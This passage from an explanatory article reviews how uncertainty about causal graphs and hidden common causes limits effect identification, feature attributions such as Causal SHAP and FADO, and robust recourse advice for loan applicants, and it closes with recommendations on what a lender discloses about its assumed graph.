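Causal effects often can't be identified when the graph is uncertain. In *Do-calculus when the True Graph Is Unknown*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo drew random graphs with five variables. When X did affect Y, many effects were identifiable from the true graph, but almost none from the class of graphs that fit the same independences. Telling the algorithm the causal order of the variables helped only slightly, because an order doesn't rule out hidden common causes.

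Their method therefore returns a set of answers. Suppose education, income and savings are all related, come in that causal order, and show no independences. For the effect of income on savings, the set would contain:

- the observed distribution of savings at that income;
- the same distribution adjusted for education;
- the overall distribution of savings, which means no effect;
- "NA", because the effect is not identifiable in some of the graphs.

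This is less satisfying than a single number, but a lender that reported only one of the first three would be choosing a graph without disclosing that choice. An analyst could also calculate bounds that cover every graph in the class, as *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) proposes.

### How well do methods find hidden common causes?

Blöbaum and colleagues tested this by taking known networks, hiding some of the variables, and trying to identify which pairs of the remaining variables shared a hidden cause. They compared FCI with two neural networks trained on simulated datasets, their own FoundCause and another called CDFM. The F1 score combines the share of confounded pairs that a method finds with the share of the pairs it reports that are correct. A method that finds 20% of the confounded pairs and is right about 20% of the pairs it reports scores 0.2, and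 a perfect method scores 1.

| Test | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data like FoundCause's training data | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Five networks with hub variables hidden | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| Fourteen benchmarks with random variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

Even when the hidden variables were hubs, meaning variables with at least two direct effects, the best score was only 0.202. It was 0.087 when the hidden variables were chosen at random.

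FCI can't report a confounded pair when one variable affects the other, so the test is partly unfair to it. But leaving out such pairs raised its score only to 0.228 when hubs were hidden, and raised the best score only to 0.158 when randomly chosen variables were hidden. All three methods used their default settings, and tuning might help somewhat. On present evidence, though, the absence of a bidirected edge from a learned graph isn't a good reason to believe there is no hidden cause.

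Detecting a hidden cause also doesn't identify it, which is why *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) treats detection and identification as separate aims. A lender that correctly learned income ↔ postcode would still not know that family background was the hidden cause, or what data to start recording.

### Explanations built on a learned graph

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate Shapley attributions using a graph learned from the data with the PC algorithm, which resembles FCI but assumes no hidden common causes. They estimate the strength of each effect with IDA, which calculates the effect under every graph consistent with PC's output. Hyttinen and colleagues note that IDA also assumes no hidden variables. Ng and colleagues state this assumption only in their conclusion, where they leave FCI to future work.

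In the lender's example, an extra unit of income adds 1 to savings in the world with family gifts and 1.5 in the world without them. PC would find that income and savings are related but not which affects the other, so IDA would return two possible effects of income on savings, 1.5 and 0. Neither is the true effect in the world with family gifts, which is 1.

One test of Causal SHAP used simulated data in which smoking and stress raise both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, while coffee has no effect on the risk. PC recovered the graph, and Causal SHAP correctly gave coffee no credit. But the data included both common causes. If smoking were missing, coffee and lung cancer would remain related among people with the same stress, so PC would keep an edge between them. Coffee could then get credit for the risk.

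Causal SHAP's method also mixes up whether coffee affects the real outcome with whether the model responds to coffee. It multiplies each feature's attribution by the feature's estimated share of the effects on the real outcome, then rescales the results to add up to the prediction. A standard method that treats the features as independent gave coffee a credit of about 1.8, which suggests that the trained model does respond to coffee, and an auditor who saw only Causal SHAP's zero would miss this.

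On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP scored best on one common measure of accuracy, but its lead over the next method was less than 0.001 on both datasets, far smaller than the variation between runs. Features that help prediction also do well on this test whether or not they cause anything.

Starting with FCI doesn't solve the problem if later steps discard its circles and bidirected edges. In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) run FCI twice, with categories encoded differently, and keep an arrow only if it appears more often than its reverse. They then use the sign of a correlation to decide whether a feature counts for or against an outcome. In the subscription example, discounts made renewal more likely but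 were negatively correlated with it, so this step would get the sign wrong. They also forbid arrows out of the outcome, which in their diabetes dataset rules out the possibility that diabetes raises blood glucose. They do tell readers to treat the graphs as candidate hypotheses.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents another attribution method, reports that removing or reversing edges in the causal graph made the attributions worse, while adding false edges did almost no harm. This fits the theory, because an extra edge only allows for an influence, while a missing edge rules it out.

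*FADO* estimates effects without producing a graph. It trains a neural network on simulated datasets with known effects, then uses the network to estimate how much changing each feature would change the real outcome in a new dataset. Some of the simulations include hidden common causes. On new simulations with linear equations, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 without hidden common causes and 0.74 with them. For features that had no effect, the average error rose from 0.02 to 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome.

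More training wouldn't remove this weakness, because when several causal models fit the data, the ideal network averages their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. If the training data contained only the lender's two worlds, in equal numbers, the network would estimate that an extra unit of income adds 1.25 to savings, which is wrong in both worlds.

In another test, the data included a column that was a noisy copy of a hidden common cause and had no effect on the outcome. FADO wrongly gave it average effects of 0.75, 0.34 and 0.81 in three sets of simulations, larger than the 0.37, 0.06 and 0.23 from ordinary regression. FADO did better than regression at other tasks, such as recognising columns that were consequences of the outcome, though it still gave those columns substantial effects.

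### Advice that works under several graphs

When several graphs remain possible, a lender can look for recourse that works under all of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a mortgage applicant whose data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

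The strict method lists every graph consistent with the same independences, fits equations for each, and searches for the easiest action that works in all of them. Sometimes no such action exists. For example, if the applicant can change only income and the model uses only savings, every action fails in any graph where savings affect income. A relaxed method therefore accepts actions that work in a chosen share of the graphs.

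In simulations with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, Li and colleagues lowered the share of graphs under which a recommended action must work from 100% to 80%. The number of people who received a recommendation rose from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184, so the success rate among recipients fell from 74% to 42%. At 80%, an action can be recommended even if it fails under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of those four.

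Relaxing the requirement that advice work under every candidate graph can also help. In a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, where applicants couldn't increase their savings directly, only 19 out of 1,000 received advice that met this requirement. When the advice had to work under only half the graphs, 202 received advice, and more people received advice that actually worked.

None of the candidate graphs contains a hidden common cause. Suppose the lender knows that income affects savings. Only one candidate graph then remains, and under it a better-paid job would give the refused applicant with a low income and no savings at least a 75% chance of approval. But if income and savings share a hidden cause, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. Searching across more graphs without hidden common causes would not reveal this wider range.

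### What to disclose about the graph

Li and colleagues recommend that a lender report the share of candidate graphs under which an action works and name the graphs under which it fails. They warn that this share is not a probability of success. In the simulation with 20 variables, all 436 actions from the relaxed method passed a second check against the fitted models, but only 184 worked.

When reporting attributions, the analyst should above all explain why they left out each missing bidirected edge. If a lottery decides who wins a place on a course, that is a good reason to leave out hidden causes of winning one. An expert's judgement is a weaker reason, and the output of a discovery algorithm is weaker still, given the scores above. The analyst should also report which independences they tested, and say so if the graph implied none.

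Readers also need to know how the answer would change under other graphs. For the applicant whose income and savings were both 2 and whose score equalled their savings, the lender could write: "Income gets 1.5 of the 2 points if it affects savings and the two share no hidden cause. It gets none if it doesn't affect savings. If it affects savings and they do share a hidden cause, we can't determine its share of the points from our records. We assumed no hidden cause and have not been able to test that assumption."
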